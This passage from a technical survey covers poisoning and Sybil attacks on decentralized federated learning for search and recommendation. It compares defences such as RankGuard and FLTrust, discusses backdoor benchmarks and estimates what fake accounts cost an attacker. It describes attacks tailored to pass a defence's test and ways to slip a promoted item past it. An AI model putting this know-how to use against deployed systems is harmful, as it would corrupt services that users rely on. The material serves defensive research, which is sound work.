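Clipping, trimming and medians compare updates with each other, so they depend on most of the updates being honest. RankGuard, the defence that Gregoriadis and colleagues designed for their search network, compares each incoming model with a record that attackers can't edit: the user's own past clicks. When a model arrives, the device takes these steps:

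1. It goes back through the user's past searches and finds pairs of results where the user clicked one and passed over the other. It assumes the user looked at everything down to the last click and one result beyond.
2. It calculates how probable each of those choices is under the incoming model and under its own.
3. It corrects for position, because people click results near the top partly because they are near the top.
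4. It tests statistically whether the incoming model explains the clicks better.
5. It converts the test result into a weight and mixes the two models accordingly.

For one past search *q*, a model θ gets the score

$$S(q,\theta)=\sum_{(i,j)}\rho_{ij}\,\log P_\theta(i\succ j)$$

where the user clicked *i* and passed over *j*. The weight $\rho_{ij}$ corrects for position. RankGuard's rankings involve some chance, so the device can compare the probability of the order it displayed with the probability of the same list with *i* and *j* swapped. $\rho_{ij}$ is the swapped list's share of the two. If the displayed order was four times as likely, the choice counts for 0.2, since the order itself may explain the click. If both orders were equally likely, it counts for 0.5.

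Let $X_q$ be the incoming model's score minus the device's own on search *q*. Over *n* searches with average $\bar X$ and standard deviation $s_X$, the test statistic and the weight *w* of the incoming model are

$$t=\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar X}{s_X},\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4t}}$$

Suppose an incoming model fits Ana's clicks slightly worse than her own model does, by 0.02 on average with a standard deviation of 0.2. After 25 searches, *t* is −0.5 and the incoming model gets a weight of 12%. After 100 searches, the same gap gives a *t* of −1 and a weight of 1.8%.

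A device with little history is poorly protected. Gregoriadis and colleagues write that weak evidence keeps the weight near zero, but their formula gives a weight of one half when *t* is zero, the same as with no defence.

In a test of how quickly the protection develops, a device compared a ranker with a copy that had taken a single training step in the wrong direction. The device rejected the copy almost completely once it had about 40 past searches to check. It needed only 10 searches to do the same for a copy that had moved ten times as far in that direction. A new user would probably need more searches, because the ranker in the test had already trained on 1,000 searches and the simulated user never clicked an irrelevant result.

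### Search quality with 20% of nodes malicious

The table shows honest nodes' average nDCG@10 on WEB30K with perfect clicks. Nodes that train alone score 0.326, and nodes that know which peers to ignore score 0.415. FLTrust, another defence that uses the user's own data, accepts a model only if the change points in roughly the same direction as the user's own training.

| Defence | Fake clicks (FLIP) | LIE | IPM |
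|---|---|---|---|
| RankGuard | 0.404 | 0.391 | 0.392 |
| FLTrust | 0.403 | 0.400 | 0.317 |
| Clipping | 0.366 | 0.247 | 0.240 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.228 |

With clipping or trimming, honest nodes stayed above the local-only baseline under fake clicks but fell far below it under the other two attacks. Under LIE, clipping did no better than no defence (0.247 against 0.245), and trimming did worse. LIE keeps poisoned models within the normal spread of honest ones, so a rule that filters outliers catches few of them.

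The pattern holds across the four datasets and three kinds of clicks. RankGuard beat training alone in 33 of the 36 combinations and fell short by at most 0.013 in the other three. Clipping beat training alone in 12 combinations and trimming in 11, all under fake clicks.

Under fake clicks on Istella with the noisiest kind of user, though, RankGuard scored only 0.303, while clipping scored 0.429. A user's own record is unreliable when many of its clicks are mistakes, so pooling other people's models helps more. Clipping and trimming also had an advantage in these tests because the researchers gave the nodes using them the true malicious share, which RankGuard doesn't need.

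### From no malicious nodes to half the network

Gregoriadis and colleagues then varied the malicious share from 0% to 50% with RankGuard switched on. With perfect clicks, the share made almost no difference, and all the curves ended near an nDCG@10 of 0.4 under all three attacks. Noisier clicks slowed training and made the results more variable.

The curves can be so flat because poisoned models may receive little weight even when many nodes are malicious. If devices give honest models an average weight of 0.5 and poisoned ones 0.01, poisoned models receive about 0.5% of the total weight when 20% of nodes are malicious and 2% when half are. In the averaging model, a poisoned share that small usually does little harm. If the test worked less well and poisoned models got a weight of 0.2, they would receive 29% of the total when half the nodes are malicious.

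Training broke down in one combination, IPM with navigational clicks and half the nodes malicious. The score stalled at about 0.25, compared with about 0.4 at every lower malicious share. If the sweep used WEB30K, as seems likely from the scores, 0.25 is also below the 0.305 that nodes with these clicks reach when training alone. Gregoriadis and colleagues suspect that navigational users' few, well-aimed clicks produce a less noisy training step, and that reversing it therefore does more focused damage.

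The researchers also read the stall as a sign that RankGuard needs an honest majority. That seems too general, because the same attack at the same share didn't stall training with informational clicks, and RankGuard doesn't count votes. With LIE and informational clicks, nodes scored higher when half the network was malicious than when there was no attack. They again treat LIE as mild noise, which they think can help a model that learns from noisy clicks.

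Gregoriadis and colleagues note that the network always has 100 nodes, so a higher malicious share also means fewer honest nodes and fewer useful models to learn from. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the added attackers. Some of the loss at 50% might therefore have occurred even if the 50 malicious nodes had sent nothing. This matters less where the curves stay flat, since neither effect was large there.

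### When the attacker knows the user's history

The sweep covers attacks that were not designed to pass RankGuard's test. Gregoriadis and colleagues also built one that was, which assumes the attacker knows the victim's model and complete click history. The attacker first overtrains a copy of the victim's model on that history so that the copy does very well on the test. The attacker then adjusts the copy to undo honest learning while keeping its predicted weight high.

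The attack worked. After 175 searches per node, the score was 0.28, and nodes would have done better alone. Part of the damage was indirect. Nodes also rejected honest models throughout, because these can't score as well on the test as a model tailored to it.

The remedy is to test each incoming model on a fresh random fifth of the user's history, so the attacker can't predict the exact weight. With this change, the score passed 0.4 at the same point in training. However, poisoned models received more weight than honest ones until nodes had about 120 searches each.

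Gregoriadis and colleagues conclude that the random version neutralizes the attack once users have enough history. But the attacker they tested had planned for a predictable test. An attacker who knows a user's full click history could also draw random fifths of it and look for a model that does well on most of them. That much knowledge is a strong assumption, so this is a worst case, but the experiment doesn't show that the random version would stop such an attacker.

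Promoting a single item could be a more practical way to get past RankGuard. Suppose a malicious user sends Ana a good model after changing only film D's embedding. If film D has never appeared in her lists, none of her past choices involves it, so the change doesn't affect the test. If the rest of the model is better than hers, her device will accept nearly all of it, including the change to film D. Her history starts to count against the film only after she has seen it in her lists and passed over it. Changing one item alone is easy in a recommender's item table, but harder in the search rankers used in these experiments because they score documents by shared features.

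### Backdoors with 15% of nodes malicious

*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026), a benchmark published in August, tested 13 defences against targeted attacks on image and sensor tasks. The standard network has 20 nodes, each with fixed links to 10 others. Three of the nodes are malicious and try to plant a backdoor in the honest nodes' models. The Neurotoxin attack hides the backdoor in parts of the model that honest training rarely changes, while the A3FL and IBA attacks optimize the trigger.

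The table gives results for classifying traffic signs when nodes hold different mixes of signs. Attack success is the fraction of triggered images that the worst-affected honest node misclassifies as the attacker intends. The last column gives the lowest accuracy on clean images of any honest node across the three attacks.

| Defence | Neurotoxin success | A3FL success | IBA success | Clean accuracy |
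|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 29.1% | 52.7% | 74.6% | 93.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 11.5% | 39.0% | 66.4% | 93.8% |
| M-Krum | 77.3% | 85.1% | 84.1% | 89.9% |
| FLAME | 6.4% | 36.4% | 67.9% | 93.0% |
| UBAR | 7.3% | 26.1% | 40.2% | 79.5% |
| ABALANCE | 9.5% | 7.4% | 37.0% | 92.9% |

M-Krum keeps a group of updates that lie close together. FLAME groups similar updates, discards the rest and adds noise. UBAR picks the nearest models and then checks them on the node's own data. ABALANCE, the researchers' own extension of BALANCE, adapts its distance limit to the models a node receives.

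Bouchiha and colleagues count a defence as failing when attack success reaches 50%. They tested 13 defences on traffic signs and on photographs of ten kinds of object, with data spread evenly and unevenly, which makes 52 combinations per attack. In their results table, defences failed in 11 combinations under Neurotoxin, 18 under A3FL and 40 under IBA. On the photographs, all 13 failed under IBA.

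UBAR's results support the worry about RankGuard. Against A3FL on the photographs, UBAR did worse than any other defence, and the attack succeeded about 80% of the time. Bouchiha and colleagues explain that testing models on local data gives little protection against a backdoor, because the poisoned model does well on ordinary inputs. UBAR did much better on traffic signs, so such tests can be useful, but they measure general quality, which a targeted attacker takes care to preserve.

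Some defences also became weaker without a server. On a task of recognizing people's activities from phone sensors, a defence called SPP held Neurotoxin's success rate to roughly 20% when a server ran it, but the rate reached nearly 100% when each node ran SPP on its neighbours' models. Each node receives too few models to identify the unusual ones reliably, and once its own model is contaminated, poisoned models start to look normal. This result contradicts Zheng and colleagues' expectation that small neighbourhoods offer protection, although their devices exchange gradients rather than whole models.

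The 15% in these results is not a threshold, because the benchmark tests nothing lower. In a separate test on easier tasks with a shorter attack, Bouchiha and colleagues raised the malicious share from 15% to 50%:

- M-Krum, FLAME and ABALANCE kept attack success low at shares of 15% to 25%. On handwritten digits, it ended at 11% to 12%, which may be no success at all, since about a tenth of the test images would show the target digit anyway.
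- At 40%, the same three defences still held it to 20% on the phone-sensor task.
- On traffic signs, they deteriorated sharply once the share passed 33%.

M-Krum therefore appears to fail at 15% but cope with 25%, on the same traffic signs and against the same A3FL attack. The length of the attack probably explains much of the difference. The main tests ran the attack for 30 rounds and recorded its highest success, while this one used a short attack and measured success at the end of training, when honest updates had had time to weaken the backdoor.

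### Why 15% looks both safe and unsafe

El Mrini and colleagues got much more reassuring results than the benchmark with the same photographs and the same share of malicious nodes, 3 out of 20. In each round, honest nodes drew 6 new peers, averaged each model with those nearest to it and then took a trimmed mean. Their models classified close to 75% of the photographs correctly under three untargeted attacks. Drawing all 19 peers every round did no better. On handwritten digits, El Mrini and colleagues report very high accuracy with 10 malicious nodes out of 100 and with 6 out of 30 (20%).

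These strong attackers saw the honest models before acting and could send each victim a different poisoned one, but they aimed only to lower accuracy. In the benchmark, the worst honest node's clean accuracy under IBA was between 71% and 85%, depending on the defence and the data, while the backdoor worked on at least about 68% of triggered photographs. A system can therefore classify most ordinary photographs correctly at a 15% share while its backdoor works most of the time. El Mrini and colleagues didn't test backdoors, so their defence might have the same weakness. The two studies used different models, so their accuracies don't show which system is better.

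El Mrini and colleagues also gave nodes fairly similar sets of photographs, whereas the benchmark's main tests include much less even splits. How evenly the data is spread can matter more than a large change in the malicious share. In tests on traffic signs with three malicious nodes, A3FL succeeded against M-Krum 4.9% of the time when the data was spread evenly and 85.1% of the time when it was spread unevenly. People's tastes make recommendation data uneven, so the second figure is probably the better guide to the risk.

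At a 20% malicious share, trimming seems to work for El Mrini and colleagues and fail for Gregoriadis and colleagues, although both tested versions of LIE and IPM. One possible explanation is the number of models per decision. In El Mrini and colleagues' 30-node network, each node combined its own model with 15 others and trimmed enough to handle all 6 malicious nodes appearing at once. Gregoriadis and colleagues' search nodes used batches of 7 and trimmed for the average malicious share, 1.4 models per batch. A batch of 7 contains at least two malicious models about 43% of the time and at least three about 14% of the time, so the trimming would often leave poison behind. The extra averaging of nearby models probably helped El Mrini and colleagues too. Rerunning the search experiment with larger batches and trimming for the worst likely batch would show how much of the failure comes from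 LIE and IPM themselves.

The choice of measure can change how successful the same attack appears. The benchmark reports the result for the worst-affected honest node. With three malicious nodes placed at random, about two of the 17 honest nodes would have all three as neighbours, a neighbourhood share of 30%. The exposure ratio instead averages over users. If a backdoor always worked on one honest node and never on the other 16, the benchmark would report 100% success, while the average would be 6%.

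## How large a share an attacker can obtain

Researchers can simulate an attack with any malicious share, but a real attacker has to obtain the accounts. The attacker can either take over real users' devices, for example with malware, or carry out a Sybil attack by creating accounts with no real person behind them.

To take over a device, an attacker must get past its security and stay undetected throughout training. A fake account only has to meet the network's conditions for joining, and open peer-to-peer networks set very few because they are designed to let strangers join without approval. One computer can also run many fake accounts. However, taking over a device gives the attacker an account with a real history, which also brings real neighbours in a recommender that matches people by taste.

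### Fake identities in real networks

BitTorrent users find files through a directory spread across their own computers. Wang and Kangasharju, in *Real-World Sybil Attacks in BitTorrent Mainline DHT*, sampled this directory every 30 minutes from December 2010 and later added decoy nodes to attract suspicious visitors. They estimated that it held around 300,000 fake identities in 2011. A single party using a few machines had created between 80,000 and 290,000 of them, depending on the month. Its software answered only two of the four kinds of message and kept no record of the identities it had claimed, so each extra identity used almost no computing resources. A malicious account in a recommender could use similarly few, because it can make up gradients without training.

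Kopyciok, Schmid and Victor (2025), in *Friend or Foe?*, looked for peers that deviated from the standard software in the network of Monero, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency. They recorded traffic at five places around the world from 2 to 4 June 2025. Of the 13,050 peers they connected to, 1,877 (14.4%) behaved abnormally, and at least 1,582 (12.1%), all in seven blocks of internet addresses, appeared to belong to one operator. These peers seem to have been monitoring users rather than disrupting the network, but they show that one party can hold over a tenth of the visible peers in a real system.

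Larger attacks have been easier to notice. *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network* (Winter, Ensafi and colleagues, 2016) examined nine years of archived records from Tor, an anonymity network run by volunteers. The largest group it found had 4,615 relays, which an attacker started in Google's cloud in December 2014. The Tor Project removed them after ten hours.

In February 2026, the operators of a botnet called Kimwolf said they had accidentally disrupted I2P, another anonymity network, by trying to connect 700,000 infected devices to it. I2P's founder told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the network normally has 15,000 to 20,000 devices a day. All 700,000 would have made up about 97% of the network, but that number is the operators' claim, and users' graphs showed tens of thousands of new arrivals. Even 20,000 would have been at least half of the network by the founder's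 count. Kimwolf also combines elements of the two methods, since the devices belonged to real people but were new, unwanted identities to I2P.

### Sixty accounts or ten thousand

Taking over 1% of existing accounts means 60 accounts in a network of 6,000 users and 10,000 in a network of one million. An attacker who adds fake accounts needs slightly more, because each one also makes the network bigger. To reach a population share β alongside *H* honest users, the attacker must add

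$$F=\frac{\beta H}{1-\beta}$$

accounts. The table prices them at $25 each, which is roughly what Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, estimate for buying a physical device to use in an attack.

| Population share | Fake accounts among 6,000 honest users | Cost of devices | Fake accounts among 1 million honest users | Cost of devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
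| 0.2% | 12 | $300 | 2,004 | $50,000 |
| 1% | 61 | $1,500 | 10,101 | $250,000 |
| 5% | 316 | $7,900 | 52,632 | $1.3 million |
| 20% | 1,500 | $37,500 | 250,000 | $6.25 million |

These prices exclude the cost of running the attack, but they also assume one device per account, and an attacker who can run many accounts on one computer would pay far less. The 1,582 identities in Monero would make up 21% of a network with 6,000 honest users, but only 0.16% of one with a million.

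Some effects of an attack depend on the number of malicious accounts, but the chance of meeting one at random depends on their share. At a 1% share, a user who draws 50 random peers has about a 39% chance of meeting a malicious one, whether the network has 6,000 users or a million. Reaching the same fraction of users in a larger network therefore takes proportionally more accounts.

Whether an attacker can surround one user depends on the number of malicious accounts, not their share of the network. If a user has 50 neighbours, 50 malicious accounts are enough to fill every place. They would be 0.8% of a network of 6,000 but 0.005% of a network of a million. File-sharing networks have a similar weakness. In IPFS, the 20 nodes whose identifiers are closest to a file's identifier keep the record of who has that file. *Active Sybil Attack and Efficient Defense Strategy in IPFS DHT* (2025) tested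 100 random arrangements of nodes and found that an attacker could take an average of 14.31 of the 20 places. In a network of 25,000 nodes, 14 nodes are less than 0.06% of the total.

Surrounding a user would probably be harder in a recommender than in IPFS. An attacker in IPFS can see the target identifier and create nodes close to it, but in a recommender that matches accounts by taste, the attacker's accounts have to resemble a user whose history the attacker can't see. Filling 50 places therefore takes at least 50 accounts, and an attacker may need more.

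Unpopular items can follow either pattern. If an item's audience grows with the network, the item share depends on the population share. But a small restaurant might have 20 customers in the system however many people join in other cities. If those customers send the only honest updates about it, ten malicious accounts supply a third of the updates about the restaurant, even in a network of a million. Without a server, the ten accounts can mislead only the people they exchange updates with. But if the system matches people by taste or location, those may well be the restaurant's likely customers, the only people its owner needs to reach.

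### Are the shares in experiments realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2021 that research on poisoning federated learning was mostly about attackers who couldn't exist. The studies of untargeted poisoning they reviewed assumed that 20% to 50% of participants were malicious. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses federated learning to train its word predictions and had about a billion installations. Controlling 25% of them, or 250 million phones, would cost over $6 billion at $25 each.

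They proposed much lower limits for large systems, about 0.1% for data poisoning and about 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device's software. They based these limits on surveys and on discussions among practitioners, not on counts of compromised devices. They also pointed out that anyone who controlled a huge botnet could make money more easily from bank fraud, fake ad clicks or ransomware.

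In experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues, data poisoning at a 0.1% share lowered accuracy under plain averaging by 2 percentage points or less on all three datasets. Model poisoning at a 0.01% share lowered it by 10.0, 3.7 and 9.0 points. They describe plain averaging as highly robust at these shares, which is hard to reconcile with a 10-point loss. Their claim of robustness is better supported for robust aggregation, where even a 1% share usually reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

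Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the system already keeps out fake accounts, and say that a provider with millions of them should fix that problem before deploying federated learning. A company with a server can do this, but an open peer-to-peer network may have nobody to decide who joins.

The proposed limits also work poorly for small communities. On MovieLens, which has 6,040 users, a limit of 0.01% is 0.6 of an account, which would rule out model poisoning entirely. PAMN needed 60 accounts, 100 times the limit, but 60 devices would cost only about $1,500. The experiments in *Back to the Drawing Board* also measure general accuracy and leave out targeted attacks. In a federated recommender with the same 6,040 users, Yan, Hao and colleagues needed only six accounts to promote an item to everyone in their target group.

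Recent botnets suggest that the proposed limits may be low even for compromised devices. In July 2026, KrebsOnSecurity reported that the Popa botnet contained at least two million devices. Two million is 0.2% of a billion installations, or 20 times the proposed limit for model poisoning. This isn't a measured share of any training system, because the devices would also have to run the app. Popa also fits the point about easier money, since security firms linked it to a company that sells access to other people's internet connections.

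The objection to assuming large shares is therefore convincing for systems the size of Gboard, but much less so for small open networks. Whether an attacker could realistically control 20 of the 100 nodes in the simulations depends on the size of the network they represent. An attacker can easily get 20 accounts in a small community, but would need about 200,000 for the same share of a service with a million users.

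### Accounts held and accounts taking part

An attacker's share of all accounts (the nominal share) can differ from its share of the accounts taking part at a given moment (the active share). Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 19 studies in which several malicious participants plant a backdoor together. Most reported how many participants the attacker controlled, but not how many of them took part in each round. In some experiments every malicious participant joined every round, while in others the server picked participants at random.

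Lian and colleagues used 100 participants in their experiments, and the server picked 10 of them at random each round. With four attackers, the nominal share is 4%. By the hypergeometric formula, about 65% of rounds would include no attacker, 30% exactly one and 5% more than one. Because each round has 10 participants, the active share can only be a multiple of 10%, and it is usually 0% or 10%.

Their results also suggest that the number of poisoned updates matters more than the number of attackers who send them. Going from 1 attacker to 4 or 14 raised the backdoor's success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average, depending on the set-up. But in one test, a single attacker who sent four poisoned updates came within 6.1 points of the success rate of four attackers who each sent one. These experiments used image classifiers with a server, so the figures don't carry over to recommenders. The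 distinction between updates and attackers still applies, because a malicious peer that contacts people four times as often can have some of the effect of four accounts.

The two shares also differ when people go offline. If malicious accounts are online a fraction $a_m$ of the time and honest ones a fraction $a_h$, the average active share is roughly

$$\frac{\beta a_m}{\beta a_m+(1-\beta)a_h}$$

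If 1% of accounts are malicious and always online, they make up 2% of online accounts when honest users are online half the time, 4.8% when honest users are online a fifth of the time, and 17% when it is a twentieth. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that honest and compromised devices drop out at the same rate, which would keep the malicious share at 1%. That assumption is reasonable for infected phones, whose owners switch them off like anyone else, but not for fake accounts on a rented server.

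Some systems also give participants unequal influence. In Tor, many attacks depend on the fraction of traffic that an attacker's relays carry, so a few fast relays can matter more than many slow ones. A recommender that weights updates by the amount of data used to compute them would have a similar problem if accounts could claim more data than they have.

### Making fake accounts expensive

According to Winter and colleagues, John Douceur showed in 2002 that only a central authority that checks newcomers is guaranteed to prevent Sybil attacks. A recommender with a server that matches neighbours, like the one Zheng and colleagues attacked, could use that server to check identities too. But this would give the server more power and could drive away users who joined for privacy.

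Without such an authority, a network can require something for each identity, such as a solved computational puzzle or a payment in virtual currency. Mukam and colleagues mention both methods and rely on this kind of defense to rule out Sybil attacks in their work on peer samplers. The attacker's total cost grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so the defense protects large networks better than small groups. At $1 per account, a 1% share costs about $10,000 in a network of a million but only $61 in a network of 6,000. Puzzles also drain honest users' batteries, and an attacker with a server can probably solve them more cheaply than a phone can.

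Limits on internet addresses burden honest users less. Tor accepts at most two relays per address, and its users never route traffic through two relays in the same large block of addresses. If each Monero user accepted only one peer from each of the seven blocks that Kopyciok and colleagues identified, that user would accept at most seven of the operator's 1,582 identities. The same rule would do little against a botnet like Kimwolf, whose devices are spread across many home connections.

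Waiting periods give defenders time to react. One attacker's 4,615 Tor relays would have made up almost half of the directories for Tor's hidden services, but the Tor Project removed them before they had been online long enough to qualify. Slower attackers are harder to catch. A separate test of relay behaviour found six groups of malicious relays that Winter and colleagues' automatic tool missed, including one whose relays had joined gradually and had little in common.

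*Are Unreachable Nodes Truly Safe?* (2026) studies Monero's network when an attacker controls what a newcomer sees. It argues that fixing the rules for peer lists can't by itself protect users from a persistent Sybil attacker, because a gradual takeover looks like normal activity. It suggests tying identities to scarce resources and checking the network through independent channels, but leaves both for future work.

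*AetherWeave* (2026) proposes a design in which participants put up a financial stake. A node asks its peers for a random selection of addresses. A malicious peer can withhold honest addresses from this selection but can't add extra ones. If the node receives far fewer new addresses than expected, it warns its operator. The warning could reveal that someone is isolating the node, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who paid for 1% of the identities and otherwise followed the rules.

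Other defences rely on trust between people. SybilGuard and similar systems assume that attackers can create any number of accounts but find it hard to befriend many honest users. Winter and colleagues rejected this approach for Tor because its operators have no existing trust relationships. Reputation systems instead base trust on how users rate each other. *The effect of malicious peers in a gossip-based reputation system* (2009) reports that one such system, GossipTrust, was immune to a single growing group of malicious users and to a growing number of malicious pairs. However, GossipTrust isn't a recommender, and an attacker could organize accounts in other ways.

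A recommender could apply the first idea by letting devices exchange updates only with their owners' friends. An attacker would then have to persuade users, one at a time, to befriend the fake accounts. However, friends may not share tastes, which would make the exchange less useful. The restriction would also do little against stolen accounts, since an attacker who takes over someone's phone can exchange updates with that person's friends.
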